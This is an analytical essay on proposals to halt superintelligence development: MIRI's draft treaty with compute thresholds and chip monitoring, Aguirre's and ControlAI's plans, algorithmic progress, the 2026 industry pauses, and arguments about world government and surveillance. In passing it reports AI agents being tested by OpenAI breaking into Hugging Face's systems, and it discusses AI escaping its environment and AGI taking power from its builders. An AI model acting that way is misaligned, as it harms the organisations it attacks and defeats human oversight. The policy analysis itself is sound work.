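The most capable AI systems require many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and run for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Because nobody can yet build a superintelligence at home from common materials, preventing one looks more like controlling nuclear weapons than controlling pathogens. A lasting halt would need a definition of the forbidden work, ways to detect and stop it, and a rule for deciding when the halt should end.

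### Deciding what to forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't use this definition on its own, because they can't test a system before it exists, and testing it afterwards might be too late.

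The draft therefore also forbids steps towards superintelligence, and measures them mainly by how much computing they use. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on a vast set of examples. The amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

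The campaign group ControlAI wants to forbid specific capabilities. Its policy brief would ban AI that surpasses people at general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, AI that improves other AI, and any system whose developer can't make a robust case that it won't use dangerous capabilities. These rules describe what people fear, and better algorithms don't make them obsolete, but a regulator might discover a violation only by examining a finished system. Inspectors can check limits on computing in advance by counting chips, but the danger of a given amount of computing changes over time.

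### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits would rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. People could keep using existing models but couldn't improve them much. For a run in the monitored range, a country would have to disclose its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list.

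To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. *An International Agreement* calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and cheating with one small cluster would take a long time.

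Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. On their assumptions about chip speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

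Inspectors then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to compare the results. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a large model requires much faster connections than running one. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace many of these visits, but *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop.

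Countries would also share intelligence and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The two governments would still have their own intelligence agencies, and their inspectors would already be at the declared sites.

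A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

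Scher and his co-authors cite as precedents the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous. Countries that could build a superintelligence in secret are likely to be nuclear powers or their close allies.

A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Even then, other countries could attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence.

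The draft has no expiry date and only a vague rule for ending the halt. Scher and his co-authors suggest waiting until researchers have years of success in solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The council would have the final say, so most of humanity would have no vote on when the halt ends.

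### What two other plans would allow

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. He chose a figure higher than any training run had reached when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit how fast an AI system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit is meant to keep AI from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful.

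Aguirre concedes that limits this high probably wouldn't prevent an AGI capable of doing serious damage, so he relies on regulation and liability for that. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Systems lacking at least one of those properties could qualify for milder rules, which would encourage companies to build tool AI instead.

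He would enforce the limits partly through the chips themselves. A chip could have a licence for a certain amount of computing and stop working when the licence ran out. It could also prove its location by promptly returning a coded message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away. With these features, inspectors would need to make far fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on.

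Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives an example in which the United States would begin by asking companies that do business there or use American-made chips to stop training runs above the limit. It would urge other countries to do the same, and training could resume if they refused. This would be much easier to start, and to abandon, than a treaty. Aguirre sets no end date and leaves later generations free to build more powerful systems.

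ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would first use national laws and new institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would then create international institutions to stop rivalry between countries from undoing those laws, and finally develop transformative AI under human control. Meanwhile, companies could build AI under licence if they showed that it lacked the forbidden capabilities. Aguirre endorses the plan but notes that it would channel all frontier development through a single international body, which would take more political will than his own plan. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed *A Narrow Path*, considers its safety conditions costly and likely to be unpopular.

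A 20-year halt gives researchers and governments a definite period to plan around. But nobody knows whether they will have solved the safety problems by then, so a fixed term could end too soon or last longer than necessary. All three plans treat the halt as temporary, and none provides for a permanent human future without superintelligence.

### How better algorithms wear down a limit

The thousandfold gap between the MIRI limit and Aguirre's might matter for only about six years, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation.

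Suppose, for illustration, that training a superintelligence with today's algorithms would take 10²⁸ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ would then leave a safety margin of 10,000. If better algorithms divide the computing needed by *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts

*T* = ln *M* / ln *r*

years. The last column of the table shows how quickly a single H100 could do what 16 can do now.

| Yearly reduction | 10,000-fold margin | 1,000-fold margin | One H100 matches today's 16 |
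|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.4 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 5.1 years | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |

The first rate, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues examined more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, which means the computing needed falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. At those rates, a 10,000-fold margin would last between about 5.5 and 15.5 years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not track the abilities that make an AI dangerous. For image recognition, Aguirre cites a yearly reduction by a factor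 of 2.5.

The two faster rates are assumptions. A rate of 6 is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, and a rate of 16 is what their trend would give if it ran about two and a half times as fast. Both have some support from METR, which estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If algorithms everywhere sped up that much, computing needs would fall by a factor of 4 to 27 each year. But METR studied one company in the middle of a race, which a halt would presumably end.

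The 10,000-fold margin is even less certain than the rates. If superintelligence needs only 10²⁷ FLOP with present methods, the MIRI limit leaves a 1,000-fold margin and Aguirre's leaves none.

Progress can also come in jumps. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Another such advance could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less computing, which would make their limits largely useless.

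One way to deal with this is to keep lowering the limits. At the slowest rate in the table, the largest cluster allowed without registration would have to shrink from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years. After about four years, the rule would apply to a good gaming computer, assuming its graphics card has a fifth of an H100's power. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Under their draft, either of the two leading powers could also veto any lasting reduction.

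### Slowing the research, and what it costs

The other way is to slow the improvement of algorithms. A ban on large training runs would do some of this automatically, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, and techniques that work in small models often fail in large ones. Nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow algorithmic progress.

The table uses a simple model to show the range. The model assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the computing available for experiments, raised to some power *e*, and that a halt cuts that computing a hundredfold. The starting rate is from Ho and colleagues, and all the other numbers are assumed for illustration.

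| Importance of experiments (*e*) | Speed of progress afterwards | 10,000-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 13 years |
| 0.25 | 32% | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 84 years |

So a ban on large experiments might delay superintelligence by a few extra years or by most of a century. The history of the transformer suggests a delay nearer the lower end. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reports that its largest model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, more than 400 times below the level at which the MIRI draft would require reporting. Later, much larger experiments showed how far the design could go, but a ban on large runs would not have prevented its invention.

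The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members would have to prevent people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited part of this research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, could continue.

To enforce these rules, governments could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. *An International Agreement* puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Tracking those few hundred seems manageable, but more people would be able to do something dangerous as computing needs fell. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have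 some technical knowledge of the field.

These would be serious restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong. There are precedents, such as the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. AI research is also much more widespread than bomb design and has many more peaceful uses. Scher and his co-authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a halt last.

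Existing AI systems make the problem harder. The draft allows people to keep using them because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. By late 2026, according to METR's estimate, AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A halt beginning now would also have to stop people from using existing models to improve algorithms, so inspectors would need to know how people were using those models as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and his co-authors warned that monitoring would become more invasive, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited. Also, no one can recall models that developers have already released for download.

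### Whether monitoring could last forever

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international ban but don't think it could be permanent. On the book's website, their answer to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* begins with "No". They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient methods, perhaps by studying existing models, or that some rogue group will get around the ban. Biotechnology could also change the situation by producing much more intelligent people.

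They acknowledge that humanity could in theory stay where it is forever. They guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and would consider it a poor choice even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They would use the time to make people intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely.

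The practical objection is stronger than the guess about draconian control. If a small group with ordinary computers could eventually build a superintelligence, a permanent ban would have to reach every such group. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't show that algorithms can improve that far. Superintelligence may require a minimum amount of computing, and if that minimum is high enough, inspectors could keep watching only data centres. Nobody knows how high it is. Yudkowsky and Soares's preference for exploring the stars is a value judgement, and someone content with a long and pleasant human future can reasonably reject it.

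A ban can be useful even if it is temporary. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that 80 years might well be enough. A ban with a constant 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 45% chance of lasting that long. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk of failure would have to be about 0.13% or less.

If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a ban would have to prevent anyone from ever building it, which is a demanding standard for a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and India, which had not signed it, tested a nuclear device in 1974. People still consider that treaty a success because a few additional nuclear powers did not end civilisation. Enforcers of a ban on superintelligence would, however, have more chances to catch a violator, since breaking the rules on chips or training is only a step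 towards building one.

### What companies and governments had done by autumn 2026

Public support for a halt grew before any government adopted one. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to implement such a prohibition. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists national laws that could come sooner, and the group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

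AI companies initially moved away from restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Accidents then led AI companies to pause some of their training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In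 September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could be the start of an inspection system, but the companies invited them and have not agreed to a common limit.

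Governments have agreed mostly to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has no intention of slowing development.

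In a voluntary pause, a company decides what to stop and when to resume, and its rivals can't easily verify that it has stopped. The voluntary pauses of 2026 show that companies can suspend very valuable work when they are frightened enough, which Vinge's argument from competition might have given reason to doubt. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies stopped to fix particular problems. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, then within a couple of years someone else would probably reach the point where they had stopped.

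*The Scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments will probably make their main decisions in a rush, as about 15 people around President Kennedy did during the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, rather than spend years building a technical bureaucracy first. That is a good reason to develop inspection methods and secure chips now, since just registering existing clusters would take four months under the MIRI draft.

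### Lost benefits, cheating and military rivalry

A halt would have drawbacks even if everyone complied. General-purpose models would stop improving, investors would lose a lot of money, and people might die of diseases that better AI could have helped cure. Scher and his co-authors accept that their plan gives up benefits, but they would keep existing models running and allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Aguirre thinks tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. How much would be lost depends on how well specialised systems can do without better general ones, which is still unclear.

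A country might also cheat. A secret project on the scale of today's leading companies would need many chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of experts, any of whom might expose it out of fear for their own life. *An International Agreement* says that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. A government that wanted to cheat would probably start in a military data centre, because the draft agreement allows less intrusive inspections there to protect secrets.

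Military rivalry is harder to overcome, because it gives governments a reason to cheat on an agreement or refuse to sign one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no government would want a superintelligence if it understood that building one would kill everyone, including its own leaders. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world but has never used them against its enemies. If one government still disagreed, a coalition of great powers could threaten it with force.

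This reply works only if leaders think disaster is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some country might gamble on building AI if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and his co-authors say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this is far too high to accept. They are right, but a 10% risk looks much more like that gamble than like certain suicide. Aguirre's argument may persuade more generals, because it doesn't depend on extinction. He expects AGI to take power from whoever builds it, so winning the race would not give a country the control it wanted.

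Even a government that accepts the danger may keep pursuing superintelligence if it thinks its rivals will. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher notes that plans to race ahead of China would leave American companies only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. A leader who expects China to build a superintelligence anyway might still prefer those months to none. Warnings about extinction won't change that leader's mind, but reliable inspections might, because they would show whether China had stopped.

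## Whether world government, agreements or defences could hold the course

Under a ban on superintelligence, every country would give up something that might help it overtake the others. Much else that people might want from a human future, such as small armies, short working weeks and humane farms, could also put them at a disadvantage to rivals who go without it. Assadi asks what would allow people to keep such practices despite this disadvantage.

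### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition produces it and almost no one would have chosen it. Such a future need not be bad. People in a world with rival shops and political parties can still have chosen their future, provided that they set up the competition for a purpose. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that what matters is what people would have chosen beforehand. Those who live in the resulting world will probably find it reasonable, because competition changes what people want as well as how they live.

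His main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to organise a worldwide refusal, and a band that refused on its own would eventually have lost its land. He offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, since hunter-gatherers left no written account of their reasons.

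A country that declined to build superintelligence while its rivals went ahead might be in the same position as that band of Stone Age foragers. But the few governments that control most advanced chips can talk to one another, which foragers spread across a continent could not do.

Competition seems weaker than this in modern life. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules could make these countries more competitive. He gives two reasons why this freedom to keep uncompetitive policies might not last. First, incomes are far above subsistence only because economies have grown faster than populations, and economic growth must eventually stop. Second, technology has changed so quickly that competition has had little time to eliminate practices that are a disadvantage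 at any one level of technology.

The second reason counts against a stable human future, because if technology levelled off for thousands of years, competition would have much longer to change laws and customs. But Assadi's most dramatic scenarios involve digital minds that rapidly copy and edit themselves, or colonists racing to claim space. A world without superintelligence might have neither, so competition would probably change it more slowly.

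### Assadi's calculation

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could let humanity avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give one country an advantage at everyone's expense. Strong coordination between many governments could do the same without a single ruler. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could safely ignore its rivals. If none of these conditions exists, he sees no way for people to choose their future.

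Suppose *w* is the chance of a world government, *m* is the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and *d* is the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

(1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers. With assumed chances of 40%, 40% and 30%, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

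| World government | Strong coordination | Defensive advantage | Evolutionary future, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 1% |

Dismissing the possibility would require being very confident that at least one condition will hold. These figures are also conditional on humanity surviving and keeping control of its machines. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the 25% to about 23%.

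The true chance could be much higher than the lower bound, because each condition only makes choice possible. A world government, for example, might be too weak or too ignorant to steer. If steering failed one time in three even when one of the conditions held, the 25% would rise to about 50%. But the formula may also overstate the chance, because it assumes that competition always prevails when nothing restrains it. The survival of many uncompetitive practices suggests that it sometimes doesn't, at least for a few centuries.

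The remaining probability isn't the chance of a future without superintelligence either. A world government with no rivals could still decide to build one.

### One government for the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) argues that a singleton could solve problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. It could stop arms races, divide up space before colonists fought over it, and change incentives that would otherwise push society in a direction nobody wanted. It could also prevent one state from using a technological breakthrough to dominate everyone else. A singleton could be a conventional government, but Bostrom suggests that a moral code could have the same effect if its followers favoured one another and could detect violators, because outsiders would then have a selfish reason to adopt it.

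Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and he extends the trend to the whole world. Assadi points out that one can also read the same history as evidence against this, since no state has ever ruled everyone.

A world government could form without superintelligence if countries gradually gave up power to a common authority. Assadi cites the United States as a precedent. It replaced a weak confederation with a federal government that later became much stronger, although part of that change came through civil war. A new ideology might also unite countries unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa might have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

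Conquest is the other possibility. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to 15%. The United States and China each have roughly 15% today, and a similar leap could give one of them 95%. One possible cause he considers is runaway growth driven by AGI. Without it, a country with 15% of the world economy that grew by 2% a year while everyone else stagnated would need about 240 years to reach 95%. Even then, a much poorer country with nuclear weapons could deter an invasion unless someone learned to block its missiles.

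Assadi also relies on AGI to explain how a civilisation could keep to its chosen course. AGI systems could store complicated goals without error, survive indefinitely and restore an earlier version of themselves if those goals changed. Human officials die, and their successors often disagree with them. A world government run by people could end competition between countries, but it would have no comparable way to keep its own aims from changing.

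### What Bostrom's surveillance would involve

Bostrom's (2019) remedies for a vulnerable world, stronger policing and global governance, would also need a powerful central authority. Police would have to be able to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global institutions would have to be able to restrain states, including any that refused to police their own citizens.

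To show what extreme policing might look like, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras facing in several directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or police unit. People may take off the tag only in places with other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

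Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. Tool AI could do the monitoring, so nobody would have to build a superintelligence first.

Making the police reliable enough looks harder than affording them. If 8,000 would-be attackers each tried once a year, the police could miss only about one attempt in 760 million for civilisation to have good odds of lasting 10,000 years.

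False alarms would be a burden too. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, officers would face about 22 million false alarms a day. Even with 8,000 genuine attempts a year, only about one alarm in a million would be real. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He reaches no overall verdict, and told the student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he warns against waiting for a clear threat, because governments would need years to build the system and might get only days of warning. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched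 off, but a later government could then begin total surveillance just by turning it on.

Preventing superintelligence doesn't require mass surveillance of people as long as inspectors can monitor chips and data centres instead. But such surveillance might become necessary if better algorithms ever let someone build a superintelligence on ordinary computers.

### Caplan's warning

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that turning to world government for protection could lead to something worse. In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more.

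Caplan calls this estimate a guess. But a 5% risk would account for about half of the total risk a civilisation could face and still have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The estimate also implies a higher risk if a world government forms. If, for illustration, there were a 25% chance of any world government, totalitarian or not, forming in the next thousand years, Caplan's 5% would imply a one-in-five chance that it becomes a lasting tyranny.

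Caplan's reasoning is more useful than his number. He explained on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian governments last only if each generation of leaders finds successors who share its beliefs. Contact with freer countries can demoralise those successors, but a government that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals and there would be no freer countries. It could let its economy stagnate, which might make its rule more secure.

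Bostrom accepts much of this argument. He notes that when one country adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, other states can intervene, and reformers can follow the example of more successful societies. A bad singleton would remove all of those protections. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also argues that people could not escape a bad world government by moving elsewhere, and adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would have even more to follow.

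Others think the danger is real but smaller. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who recommends Caplan's chapter, guesses that even under a world government the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. That could still be higher than any sensible person would accept without a very good reason.

Caplan's argument also bears on whether refusing superintelligence would make tyranny less permanent, because he considers any technology that solves the problem of succession a great danger. Assadi lists two such technologies, machines that never die and leaders who never age, among the things that might let humanity keep to its chosen future. They would protect a tyrant's aims just as well as a good government's, so a world without them would find it harder to stay on a good course but would have a better chance of escaping a bad one. The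 risk of permanent tyranny also counts against the very long lives that Vinge hoped would make people care about the distant future, unless the law forced long-lived rulers to step down.

Smaller institutions carry some of the same risk. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that totalitarians could capture the bodies that monitor dangerous technologies and enforce agreements. It doesn't consider a permanent totalitarian regime particularly likely, because the regime's leaders would face serious technical problems and resistance from their own people and other countries. An inspectorate for AI chips could still be captured, which is a reason to give it no army and no authority over anything else.

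### Agreements without a ruler

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the state manages it or enforces private ownership, because each herder gets all the benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that had avoided this outcome without relying on the state.

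Assadi's favourite example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that no boat spoiled another's catch. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Anyone who fished in the wrong place would soon be discovered by the person whose turn it was.

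A secret AI project is much harder to police than fishing, because it might not harm anyone in particular until it succeeded. The fishers could also see one another, while governments would need inspectors and instruments to detect AI projects, much as scientists' air measurements were used to detect banned chemicals.

Much of Assadi's discussion of agreements draws on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon tries to explain why governments fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units from the fighting itself. The first country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and the second can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70 units is therefore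 better for both than fighting.

Private information can eliminate this range of possible settlements. If the first country believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 units. If the second believes the first has only a 40% chance, it will concede no more than 50. They could resolve the disagreement by revealing everything they know, but a country that reveals a secret weapon helps its enemy prepare for it. Each side also gains by pretending to be stronger than it is.

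The other obstacle is commitment, because no court can force a powerful state to keep its promise. Even if both countries agree on the odds in a war, the first might use its new territory to grow stronger and then demand the rest. The second may prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance.

Both obstacles apply to a halt on superintelligence. Governments don't know how far their rivals have got or what they are hiding, and a country that sincerely stops can't prove that its next leader won't start again. Inspections address the first obstacle directly, but they help with the second only if other countries discover a violation early enough to respond.

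A simple calculation shows how good inspections would have to be. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if others catch it in time, and that they do so with probability *q*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the prize for cheating is as large as the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a government. If the prize is nine times as large, inspectors need a 90% chance, and if it is 99 times as large, they need 99%. A government that believes superintelligence would bring it control of the world will be very hard to deter, but one that expects to lose control of it has little reason to cheat. Convincing leaders of the danger therefore lowers the detection rate that inspectors need.

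Assadi describes some ways to strengthen agreements. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues propose that countries joining environmental treaties deposit large sums, which they would forfeit if they broke the rules. This would increase *L*, although even an enormous deposit might look small next to the hoped-for gains from superintelligence. Cryptographers have invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a government might use these proofs to show that it was complying without exposing military secrets.

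Countries would still have to trust the inspection equipment. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards programmers for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, asked entrants to subvert a disarmament inspection. The winning program passed its tests but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed to dismantle bombs it had kept. Rivals building an inspection system together would need to check one another's work carefully, and preferably use several independent methods.

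Agreements depend less on superintelligence than the other parts of Assadi's model do. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs without help from AI. Assadi suggests that AI assistants could help negotiators, which tool AI could do. More speculatively, he considers robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty, and AGIs that prove their intentions by showing each other their code. He doubts that such AGIs would coordinate almost perfectly, because their inner workings might be as hard to interpret as a brain's.

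Prosperity might also help. Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that a rich neighbour is a more tempting target, but people who are already rich gain less from taking more. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth and safety, this argument is least convincing when applied to leaders who fear conquest.

### Deudney's mutual restraint

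In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney proposes an alternative to both world government and unrestrained rivalry between states. He argues that people are insecure when nobody restrains their neighbours and also when nobody restrains their ruler. Republics try to avoid both dangers by dividing power among institutions that check one another. Deudney thinks states could do something similar by binding themselves together without creating a central government strong enough to dominate them.

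Deudney's main historical example is the early United States, which he calls the Philadelphian system. The states gave up the right to wage war on one another but kept their own militias, while the federal government had a small army and divided powers. Deudney believes that nuclear weapons have made rivalry between states intolerably dangerous, much as earlier weapons did over smaller areas. He would respond with deep arms control, so that no country could attack suddenly and each could check that the others couldn't either.

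This principle would count against the small council in the MIRI draft, where the United States and China approve inspections, judge violations and decide when the halt ends. A separate body could do each of those jobs, with members from many countries and fixed terms of office. Courts could hear complaints about inspectors. Capturing one body would not give anyone control of the others, which partly answers Caplan. But every additional check would give a cheat more chances to delay, and a secret training run might take only weeks.

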